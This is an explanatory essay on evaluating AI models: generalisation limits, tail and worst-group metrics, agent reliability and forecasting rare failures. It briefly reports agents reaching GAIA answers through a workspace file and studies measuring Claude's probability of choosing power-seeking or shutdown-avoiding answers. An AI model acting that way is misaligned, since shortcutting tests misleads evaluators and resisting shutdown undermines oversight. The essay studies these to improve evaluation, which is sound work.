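In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gathered 44,785 problems from three mathematics collections and one set of healthcare exam questions. They used a language model to measure how similar the problems were in meaning, picked the 2,000 closest to the centre of one cluster, and trained two small Qwen2.5 models on those alone. They tested the models on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training set. The table shows how much this training changed each model's accuracy.

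| Model | Closest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |

The steady decline in both models is better evidence than the reversal at the end. With 80 problems in each set, a loss of 2.5 points is two problems, which could be chance. The farthest set may also contain a different mix of subjects, so distance in meaning might partly reflect the difference between mathematics and medicine.

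The two models also had trouble with altered rules. Chen and colleagues rewrote problems to include a false premise that the model had to accept, such as a new order for arithmetic operations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary mathematics scored 74.8% on the standard problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. In one example the team examined, it used the usual order of operations instead of the new one.

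#### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

*OMEGA*, a mathematics benchmark presented at NeurIPS 2025, distinguishes three ways a problem can go beyond the training data. Sun, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 1,000 problems and tested it on each kind separately.

*Exploratory* generalisation means using a known method on a harder problem, such as counting the rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on eight-sided ones. Training helped here. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the practised levels of difficulty and reached 83% at higher levels. In a summary of *OMEGA* for the Allen Institute for AI, Dziri (2025), who co-wrote the study, reports average gains of 38 percentage points on familiar problems and 19 on moderately harder ones. But the gains eventually ran out, and accuracy on the hardest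 problems about greatest common divisors stayed at 3% even when the model had practised on every easier level.

*Compositional* generalisation means combining skills that the model learned separately. In one test, a model trained to find common divisors of whole numbers and to solve polynomial equations had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Accuracy on the individual skills often rose a lot, in one case from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on the combined problems typically rose by less than 6 points. Closely related skills combined somewhat better.

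*Transformative* generalisation means giving up a familiar method for a new one. For example, a model might be trained to count arrangements of letters by listing every case, then tested on a problem where it is far easier to count all the arrangements and subtract the invalid ones. After training, accuracy on such problems was often still 0%. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy by 56 points where the usual method worked, but lowered it from 70% to 40% where a new method was needed.

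These results show how narrow training affects a small model. They are much weaker evidence about frontier models trained on a huge variety of problems, because a method that is new to a model trained on 1,000 similar exercises may be familiar to one with broader training. Sun and colleagues also tested four stronger models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that their accuracy fell towards zero as problems became more complex, though the newest of those models dates from April 2025.

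### The case for wider training and more reasoning

Many researchers and developers would reply that all these causes become weaker with scale. Whether an input is novel depends on the training data. With a billion random boards instead of a million, the puzzle model would have seen more than 300 that were within 20 moves of the solution, and a developer who knew about the problem could add some. Broad training also supplies the parts from which a model can build new combinations. Ten attributes with ten values each have ten billion combinations, but a model that can combine the values only has to learn 100 of them.

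D'Amour and colleagues provide some support for this. Besides the 50 ordinary networks, they tested a larger network that had first trained on 300 million other photographs. It beat the smaller networks by about 10 points on ordinary images, scoring 86.2%, and by 36 points on pixelated images, scoring 55.5%. Broader training helped most where the small networks were weakest. Results still depended on the seed, though the spread between versions became smaller on pixelated images and larger on images with altered contrast.

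A model can also work out at test time what it didn't learn in training, and a few examples in the prompt may be enough. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that examples greatly raised two models' probability of giving the right answer about images that contradicted their expectations. Their answers about ordinary images barely changed.

#### Obscure languages, with tools

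Three months after the *EsoLang-Bench* study, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported a much larger recovery in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave six coding agents the same 80 problems in four of the five languages. The agents could write files and run their programs without limit, and had three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%.

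These two agents often avoided writing in the obscure language. They wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code for them, which let them use named variables and reusable functions. GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck, taken from both studies, show how much this helped:

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2.5% |
| Revise its answer up to five times after seeing errors | 6.2% |
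| Use the full workspace, but write Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Use the full workspace in any way | 98.8% |

The second and third rows aren't strictly comparable because the two studies differ in other ways. The last two rows can be compared directly, and they show an agent turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one.

Not every agent could do this. The other four averaged between 11.3% and 66.3% across the four languages, although all six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified. Telling weaker agents about the strategy made little difference. When Sharma and colleagues instead gave them a small library of Python helper code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 64, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

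The results also count against rarity as the main explanation. Whitespace, a language written in spaces, tabs and line breaks, has about a sixteenth as many labelled repositories as Brainfuck. Yet Haiku solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck.

### Does the tail shrink, or does it move?

A model's tail is the set of inputs it handles worst. Everyone agrees that newer models have overcome many well-known failures, but there is disagreement about whether they have fewer failures overall or about as many on different inputs.

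*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay about reasoning models from early 2025, describes simple tasks that the models failed. It grants that models would easily learn these tasks if developers trained them on the tasks, but raises the concern that all their other training had not been enough. On this view, a later model's success on the same tasks is weak evidence of progress, because the developer may have trained on them after the essay appeared.

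Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, goes further and argues that models generalise well only to tasks very close to those they trained on. The post calls problems like Navier–Stokes, a question about the equations of fluid flow, the best possible case for AI because a computer can check the proof. The point about checking is fair, but the claim about closeness is hard to test. GPT-5.4's success with Brainfuck could count as mastering a distant task, or as staying close to its training by writing Python. To test the claim, researchers would need to fix a measure of distance before seeing the results.

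New failures are also weak evidence, because people who search for mistakes will find some in any imperfect model, and the examples they publish don't show how common those mistakes are.

Better evidence would come from giving an old and a new model the same questions, chosen without regard to which model fails them, and counting both the failures the new model fixes and those it adds. Suppose the old model fails 100 out of 1,000 questions and the new one fails 40. If the old model also failed all 40, the new model has fixed 60 failures and added none, so the tail has shrunk. But if the old model solved 30 of the 40, the new model has fixed 90 failures and added 30, so its tail is smaller but consists mostly of new failures. Each model's overall score is the same in both cases.

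*Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind's benchmark, consists of easy questions that older models got wrong, so it shows that many old failures have gone but would miss most new ones. The reinforcement-learning studies show that training can add failures in small models. For example, accuracy on the matrix problems fell by 30 points. It is less clear whether this also happens in frontier models, which are trained on many kinds of problem at once.

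The coding results are harder to explain by training on known failures. GPT-5.4 did badly on the obscure languages without tools and almost perfectly with them, so the improvement didn't require retraining on the test. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are also harder to explain this way, although those games all share one format. In both cases, the model could try something, see what happened and correct itself. These results support the view that the tail of badly handled inputs is shrinking for tasks with quick and reliable feedback. They are weaker evidence for tasks such as reading an X-ray, where a wrong answer may produce no error message.

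## How should worst-case and tail performance be reported?

There are several ways to measure whether a model's tail has shrunk, and they can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a developer tests a model on ten subgroups of 100 questions each, and it scores 99%, 98%, 98%, 97%, 97%, 96%, 95%, 94%, 70% and 40%.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 88.4% |
| Median | 96.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 40% |
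| Average of the worst two subgroups | 55% |
| Average of the worst three subgroups | 68% |
| Accuracy on the worst 25%, from CVaR | 62.8% |

The mean of 88.4% is the chance of a correct answer for someone who asks equally often about all ten subgroups. Eight of the subgroups score at least 94%, and the other two score 70% or less.

### Worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the worst-group risk of a model f as its largest average loss on any subgroup:

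worst-group risk = max over g of R(f, P(g)),

where P(g) is the distribution within subgroup g. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, worst-group accuracy is 1 minus this number. It is also a lower limit for users with a different mix of questions. Their accuracy is a weighted average of the subgroup accuracies, and a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest part. Sampling error aside, no mix of the ten subgroups above would bring the model below 40%.

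Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on three tasks where a shortcut usually gives the right answer. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds had water behind them. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. In MultiNLI, the task was to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction.

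The table compares standard training with a method that concentrates on whichever subgroup currently has the highest loss and stops training early.

| Task | Standard: average | Standard: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

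Someone who chose by average accuracy would pick the standard model every time, gaining 1 to 4 points of average accuracy but losing 12 to 47 points on the worst group.

### Averages over the tail

Worst-group accuracy reflects only the lowest-scoring subgroup, so in the ten-subgroup example it would still be 40% if the other nine scored 41%. A *worst-k average* covers more of the tail by averaging the k lowest scores. With the example's original scores, it is 55% for k = 2. However, it gives a subgroup with ten questions as much weight as one with ten thousand.

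Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem because it averages over a share of the cases instead of a number of subgroups. Let L be the loss, in this example a subgroup's error rate, and let α be the worst fraction of cases to include. Then

CVaR = c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / α,

where c is the smallest loss within that worst fraction. The worst 25% of cases consist of the two weakest subgroups and half of the third weakest, which has an error rate of 6%, so c = 6%. The two weakest have error rates of 60% and 30%, which exceed c by 54 and 24 points. Each holds a tenth of the questions, so the expected excess is 5.4 + 2.4 = 7.8 points. CVaR is therefore 6 + 7.8/0.25 = 37.2% errors, or 62.8% accuracy. For α = 20%, it comes to 45% errors, the same result as the worst-two average.

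CVaR is much less useful when each case is a single question with a right or wrong answer. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that CVaR depends only on the mean when the fraction of results below the maximum is less than α. The model above gets 11.6% of questions wrong, so the worst 20% of questions include all of its errors plus some correct answers, and its accuracy on them is 8.4/20 = 42%. A model that scored 88.4% on every subgroup would also get 42%. For α = 10%, both models would get 0%, because the worst 10% of questions would all be errors.

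CVaR is more informative when losses are graded, as with subgroup error rates, success rates over repeated attempts or the severity of each mistake. Suppose one system scores 1 in 88% of runs, 0.5 in 8% and 0 in 4%, while another scores 1 in 92% and 0 in 8%. Both average 0.92, but the worst 10% of runs average 0.3 for the first system and 0.2 for the second.

Reports should state in words which fraction they mean, because papers use α differently. Bourigault and colleagues write α = 0.1 for the worst 10%, but *SHARP* (2026), which measures social harms in language models' answers, writes α = 0.95 for the worst 5% of prompts.

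CVaR also needs more data than a mean, because only 100 of 1,000 test runs fall in the worst 10%. Bourigault and colleagues reduce the amount of testing needed by testing the steps of a process separately. A short pilot estimates which steps affect the worst outcomes most, and most of the remaining testing goes to those steps. In a small simulated task in which an agent walks beside a cliff, this reduced the estimate's mean squared error by 76% compared with complete runs of the same total length. But the method works only if the tester can restart the process from a chosen step, and a pilot can miss a rare disaster. In a test with six language models, the estimates for two of them were less accurate than when testing was split evenly between steps. A version that also gave weight to frequently visited steps avoided this problem.

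The safest choice is to publish the whole distribution of subgroup scores, because any single number, including a measure of unevenness such as HARMONY, hides whether the model has one very weak subgroup or several mediocre ones. Ten scores fit on one line, and for hundreds, a chart can show what share of subgroups falls below each score while a table lists the lowest-scoring subgroups by name.

### The lowest score is partly bad luck

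Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on each of 20 subgroups, and a test has 50 questions for each. The subgroup scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. The lowest will typically be about 82% and the highest about 97%. Reporting a worst-group accuracy of 82% would therefore describe a weakness that doesn't exist. With 500 questions per subgroup, the lowest score would typically be about 87.5%.

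Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of the differences between groups exaggerate them for this reason. For the variance of the group scores, they calculate by how much:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In the example with 20 subgroups, the true variance is zero, so all of the observed variance is noise. Noise can be estimated and subtracted from the observed variance. When Lum and colleagues did this on a real income dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant.

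Confidence intervals help, but the usual ones are too narrow for the lowest of several subgroup scores. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 subgroups, and each subgroup is tested with 50 questions. The lowest score will be 80% or less in about 39% of tests. For a score of 40 out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from 67% to 89%, which excludes the true value. The interval is reliable for a subgroup chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because it scored worst. A simple correction is to divide the allowed error rate of 5% by the number of subgroups, which widens the interval to between 59% and 92%.

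The weak scores in the ten-subgroup example are too low to be bad luck. With 100 questions per subgroup, the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 50% for the subgroup that scored 40%, and from 88% to 97% for the one that scored 94%. But the order of the top eight could easily change in a second test.

When subgroups differ in size, the lowest score may not be the best evidence of a weakness. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) uses the lowest confidence limit instead. Suppose one subgroup scores 60% on ten questions and another scores 70% on 400. If the limits are 1.64 standard errors either side of the score, as in that paper, they are 35% and 85% for the small subgroup and 66% and 74% for the large one. The large subgroup's upper limit is lower, so there is stronger evidence that the model is weak there. The small subgroup's lower limit of 35% is a cautious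 estimate of how bad the worst case could be.

Many subgroups are too small to support any conclusion. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found only 57 of 156 clinical subgroups large enough for its test. In its simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time for subgroups of ten. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing subgroups, lets users set a minimum subgroup size. But Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups can further marginalise already marginalised people. It seems better to publish small subgroups' scores with their sizes and intervals, but exclude them when calculating the official minimum score.

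The best way to check a bad score is to find the weakest subgroup with one set of questions and then measure it with a fresh set. In the example with 20 equal subgroups, the one that scored 82% would on average score 90% the second time. A subgroup with a true accuracy of 40% would still score close to 40%.

### How to choose the subgroups

All of these measures depend on how the data is divided into subgroups. The obvious way is to use recorded attributes, such as language, age or type of task. The resulting subgroups are easy to understand, but they miss any difference that nobody recorded.

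Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, compared grouping test images by recorded attributes with grouping them by clustering. They trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 95% across groups defined by attributes such as age, sex, race, camera angle and other illnesses, and from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups produced by clustering.

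The group with 61% accuracy is less alarming than it looks, because the clustering used the model's own predictions. The group consists almost entirely of X-rays that the model had labelled as enlarged hearts, so its accuracy is roughly the share of those labels that were correct.

Another, more worrying group contained unusually many men with a high body-mass index. The model detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in this group, compared with 47% in the whole test set. Accuracy in the group was still 89%, because most of the hearts were normal. The 10% estimate is uncertain, but even the upper end of its interval (0% to 20%) is far below the overall rate.

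Clustering can reveal a factor that the records barely cover. Only 200 of the test images had pacemaker labels, yet pacemakers were typical of one of the groups on which the model performed worst. But clustering misses differences that its image features don't capture, as when it failed to separate the subsets of bone X-rays in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. It can also find groups that nobody can explain. Bissoto and colleagues' model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one group and 15% in another, although the two groups had similar recorded attributes. A hospital can't warn doctors about such a group until somebody works out what its patients have in common.

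A third approach is to search automatically for the worst part of the data. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) considers every subpopulation above a minimum size. The user chooses which attributes may define a subpopulation, and the worst-case loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the expected loss given those attributes. For a dataset on the blood thinner warfarin, the paper suggests a minimum of 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

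The same method can find the smallest subpopulation size for which performance is still acceptable. If the ten-subgroup model must be at least 80% accurate, that size is about 53% of all questions. Any mix of these subgroups at least that large will meet the standard, but a smaller one may not.

An automatic search for poorly performing groups misses weaknesses that its chosen attributes don't describe. It can also be too pessimistic, because the worst combination of cases may not match any real group of users. Sagawa and colleagues preferred predefined groups partly for this reason. Because a search compares many possible groups, its findings especially need to be confirmed on fresh data.

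### Measuring the reliability of agents

An agent can also succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this and several related problems in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study presented at the ICML conference. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

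| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with artificial tool errors ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
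| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 or 0) |
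| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 − the average severity of violations, from 0.25 (low) to 1 (high) |

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs at a task scores 0.36 for outcome consistency, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Unlike pass^k, this metric gives the maximum score to an agent that fails every time. An early version of the paper used an incorrect formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so that version's consistency figures are out of date.

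The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions in five ways, gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing and changed the data formats. Agents rated their confidence after each task, and GPT-4o judged whether they had broken any rules.

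#### What improved in 24 months

Calibration and safety improved most. Newer models' confidence matched their success rates more closely, and they broke fewer rules. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A model with poor discrimination may estimate its overall success rate well without being able to identify which of its answers are wrong. Outcome consistency remained low, and small models were often as consistent as large ones. Most models handled tool errors and changed formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied a lot.

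The study's overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability (measured by the Brier score) and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has the corrected results, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

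These ranges differ partly because of how the score works. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it fails regularly. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 0% to 50%, its outcome consistency would fall from 1 to 0. Because real progress can lower the score before raising it, the separate metrics are more informative than the overall trend.

Results also vary by benchmark, which a single average would hide. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 reports a consistency score of 0.84 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.61 on the other. The test setup can also affect results. While revising the study, the team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through a file in their workspace or copies online, and blocked these routes.

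#### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

Suppose an agent does serious damage, such as deleting a customer's records, in 1% of tasks and breaks no rules in the rest. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, the damage would lower that score by only 0.0025. The team therefore recommends treating safety as a hard requirement, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for safety failures.

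A separate safety score is still an average, though. An agent that makes a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. A buyer would want to know which of the two agents they were getting, so a report should count severe violations separately and describe each one.

#### Does capability make reliability redundant?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in important ways. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its users can learn to avoid them, which they can't do if it fails different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that greater capability would bring reliability if it made a model perfect, since a model that always succeeds is consistent and can safely be certain of every answer. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

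The objection has become somewhat stronger since the study, because later models have come close to perfect scores on some benchmarks, including *Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind's set of easy questions. But robustness still needs to be tested separately, because a perfect score under one set of conditions doesn't guarantee the same under another. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on its harness.

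Higher scores are not always better. Someone who uses a model to brainstorm may want different ideas each time, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users choose and weight the metrics to suit the task.

### What to publish beside a headline score

Repeating a whole test is expensive, so it helps to know which repetitions are worth running. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, using 150 items from a benchmark in which models must turn a request into a correct software command. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered every item ten times with the same prompt and five times with each of four altered prompts. The changes were trivial, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools.

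With identical prompts, 0.7% to 2.7% of items ever switched between right and wrong. Altering the prompts moved each model's average score by no more than about two points, but the average hid that some items went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

In the audit, altered prompts caused about 4.5 times as much variation in single items as identical reruns did for the small Llama model, 1.7 times as much for Gemini and about the same amount for the large Llama model. These ratios use the single-item rerun figures in an appendix. The audit itself reports that altered prompts caused 11 to 58 times as much variation, which is misleading because it compares prompt variation in single items with rerun variation in the score for all 150 items, where most of the noise averages out.

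The audit's practical proposal doesn't depend on the larger figure. It asks benchmark maintainers to publish four things with each headline score:

- the fixed list of test items
- the set of prompt wordings
- how much results on the same items vary between those wordings
- a small table of failure types

Knowing how a model fails can help a developer decide what to fix. Output that the software couldn't read accounted for 30% of the small Llama model's failures, 7% of the large one's and less than 1% of Gemini's. Better formatting could fix many of the small model's errors, but Gemini's failures were mostly readable commands with the wrong contents.

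The audit also advises testers to do fewer identical reruns. This seems sensible for single commands, but not for agents that take many steps. Rabanser and colleagues also used the least random settings available, but their agents' outcomes varied considerably. The audit covers only three models and one benchmark, and Chen and colleagues say its results shouldn't be generalised to longer tasks.

### A model report card

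Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. A change to the model, prompt or tools may invalidate the evidence, so the developer has to retest whatever the change affects.

The following report card combines these requirements with the measures above. The costs are in addition to an ordinary single run of the benchmark.

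| Field | What it should contain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | Model version, harness, tools, settings and test date | Almost none |
| Intended use | Expected users and inputs, and how the test data differ from the training data where known | Staff time; outsiders may not be able to find out |
| Definition of failure | What counts as an error, a refusal and a severe failure | Staff time |
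| Average | Score, confidence interval and weighting | None |
| Subgroup scores | Every score, with its size and interval, and how the tester chose the subgroups | Labels, plus about 140 items per subgroup for a margin of 5 points at 90% accuracy |
| Tail | Worst group, worst-k average and CVaR, with the fraction in words | None once the subgroup scores exist |
| Confirmation | Score of the weakest subgroups on fresh data | A second set of items for those subgroups |
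| Consistency | Success rate on each task over repeated runs, and pass^k | Four more full runs for a total of five |
| Robustness | Scores with reworded prompts, tool errors and changed formats | At least one full run per condition |
| Predictability | Calibration and discrimination | One extra question per task |
| Failure types | A count of each type, and a description of every severe failure | Time for people or another model to read the failures |
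| Changes | What has changed since the test, and which parts the developer has repeated | A partial or full retest after each change |

Scoring rare subgroups can require a lot of test data. If a subgroup makes up 1% of ordinary traffic, a random sample needs about 14,000 items to include 140 from that subgroup. Those 140 give a margin of error of 5 points, and halving it to 2.5 would require four times as many items. It usually takes less work to look for the rare cases deliberately, then weight them by their real share of traffic when calculating the average.

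Agent tests require even more work. Rabanser and colleagues' protocol requires at least 12 runs of each task: five identical runs, five with reworded instructions, one with faults and one with changed formats. Their 191 tasks therefore require about 2,300 runs per model. The Noise Floor Audit needed 4,500 answers per model, although each answer was only a single command.

A developer who can't do all of this should start by reporting the full list of subgroup scores and sizes. Readers can use it to calculate the mean, the worst-group accuracy, a worst-k average and CVaR, and to reweight the scores to match their needs. For an agent that acts without supervision, the developer should next report results from repeated runs and describe every severe failure.

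## How can failures too rare for a test set be estimated?

Worst-group accuracy and CVaR summarise failures that happened during a test, so they are little help with failures too rare to appear in it. A model with a perfect score may still fail on other inputs, and how high its failure rate could be depends mainly on the number of tests.

### What a perfect score rules out

If a model fails at a true rate p, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. When it passes them all, the usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

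(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Bounding it at 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 failure-free tests. If people use the model a billion times a day, even that rate means 10,000 failures a day, and bounding failures at one a day would take 3 billion failure-free tests. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

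The bound is too low if the tests resemble one another or if the grader misses failures. Ten rewordings of each of 100 problems make 1,000 tests, but if a model that solves one wording nearly always solves the other nine, they are worth little more than 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%. If the grader detects only half of the failures, the correct bound doubles to 6/n.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

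A pass doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000, it will almost certainly pass a test that makes the request once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly researchers at Anthropic, therefore estimated the probability that each prompt leads to a bad output, which they call the prompt's *elicitation probability*.

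Researchers can sometimes measure such small probabilities without making thousands of attempts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so software can calculate the chance of one particular harmful answer directly, even if it is one in a million.

Much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually include worse ones. The method measures how quickly the highest values rise within a small test set and extends the trend:

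1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts exceed a higher score.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. (The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign before b.)
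5. Convert that score back to a probability: p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

The straight line in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which produces the line.

With this formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of p(n) by the same fraction. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of producing a bad output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, which is two-thirds of its previous value, so the method multiplies it by two-thirds again for each further tenfold increase in n.

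| Prompts | Probability that one prompt in this many exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably see no bad outputs, yet the forecast is that a million prompts will include one with a 6.5% chance of producing a bad output. The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the second measurement had been 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the forecast would have been 0.13%.

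#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The team fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 of these requests and forecast the results for much larger sets. For comparison, they tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

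The paper reports average errors in powers of ten, and the table converts them into factors. A factor of 50 means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

| What the team forecast | Error from the ten highest scores | Error from the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad output (from 1,000 test prompts) | 20 | 320 |

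The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, so the other 28% of forecasts were off by more than that. The average absolute errors were below 2 percentage points because most of these probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

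The third row of the table matters even when no single prompt is very risky. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%.

A second set of experiments tested ordinary use rather than deliberate misuse. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that give a model a role such as health assistant. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test set has exceeded 50%, and in those cases the forecasts were off by 14 points.

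These forecasts extended to sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would mean extending the line a million-fold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales, but their experiments don't test this, and the forecasts have no error bars. The rule of three is much cruder, but it doesn't assume that the line stays straight.

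### Testing suspected weak spots more often

Developers who suspect where a model fails can test those inputs more often than users send them, then correct for having done so. This method is called *importance sampling*. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in real use and S(x) its probability in the test. F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate from n test inputs is

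rate = (1/n) × Σ F(x) × P(x)/S(x).

A failure on an input that is 500 times as common in the test as in real use therefore counts for 1/500 as much.

Suppose 0.1% of the requests to a customer-service model mix two languages. A random sample of 1,000 requests would contain about one. The developer tests 500 mixed requests and 500 ordinary ones, and the model fails on 50 of the mixed requests and none of the ordinary ones. Each failure is weighted by the share of mixed requests in real use divided by their share in the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is therefore 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Without the weights, the estimate would be 5%, which is 500 times too high.

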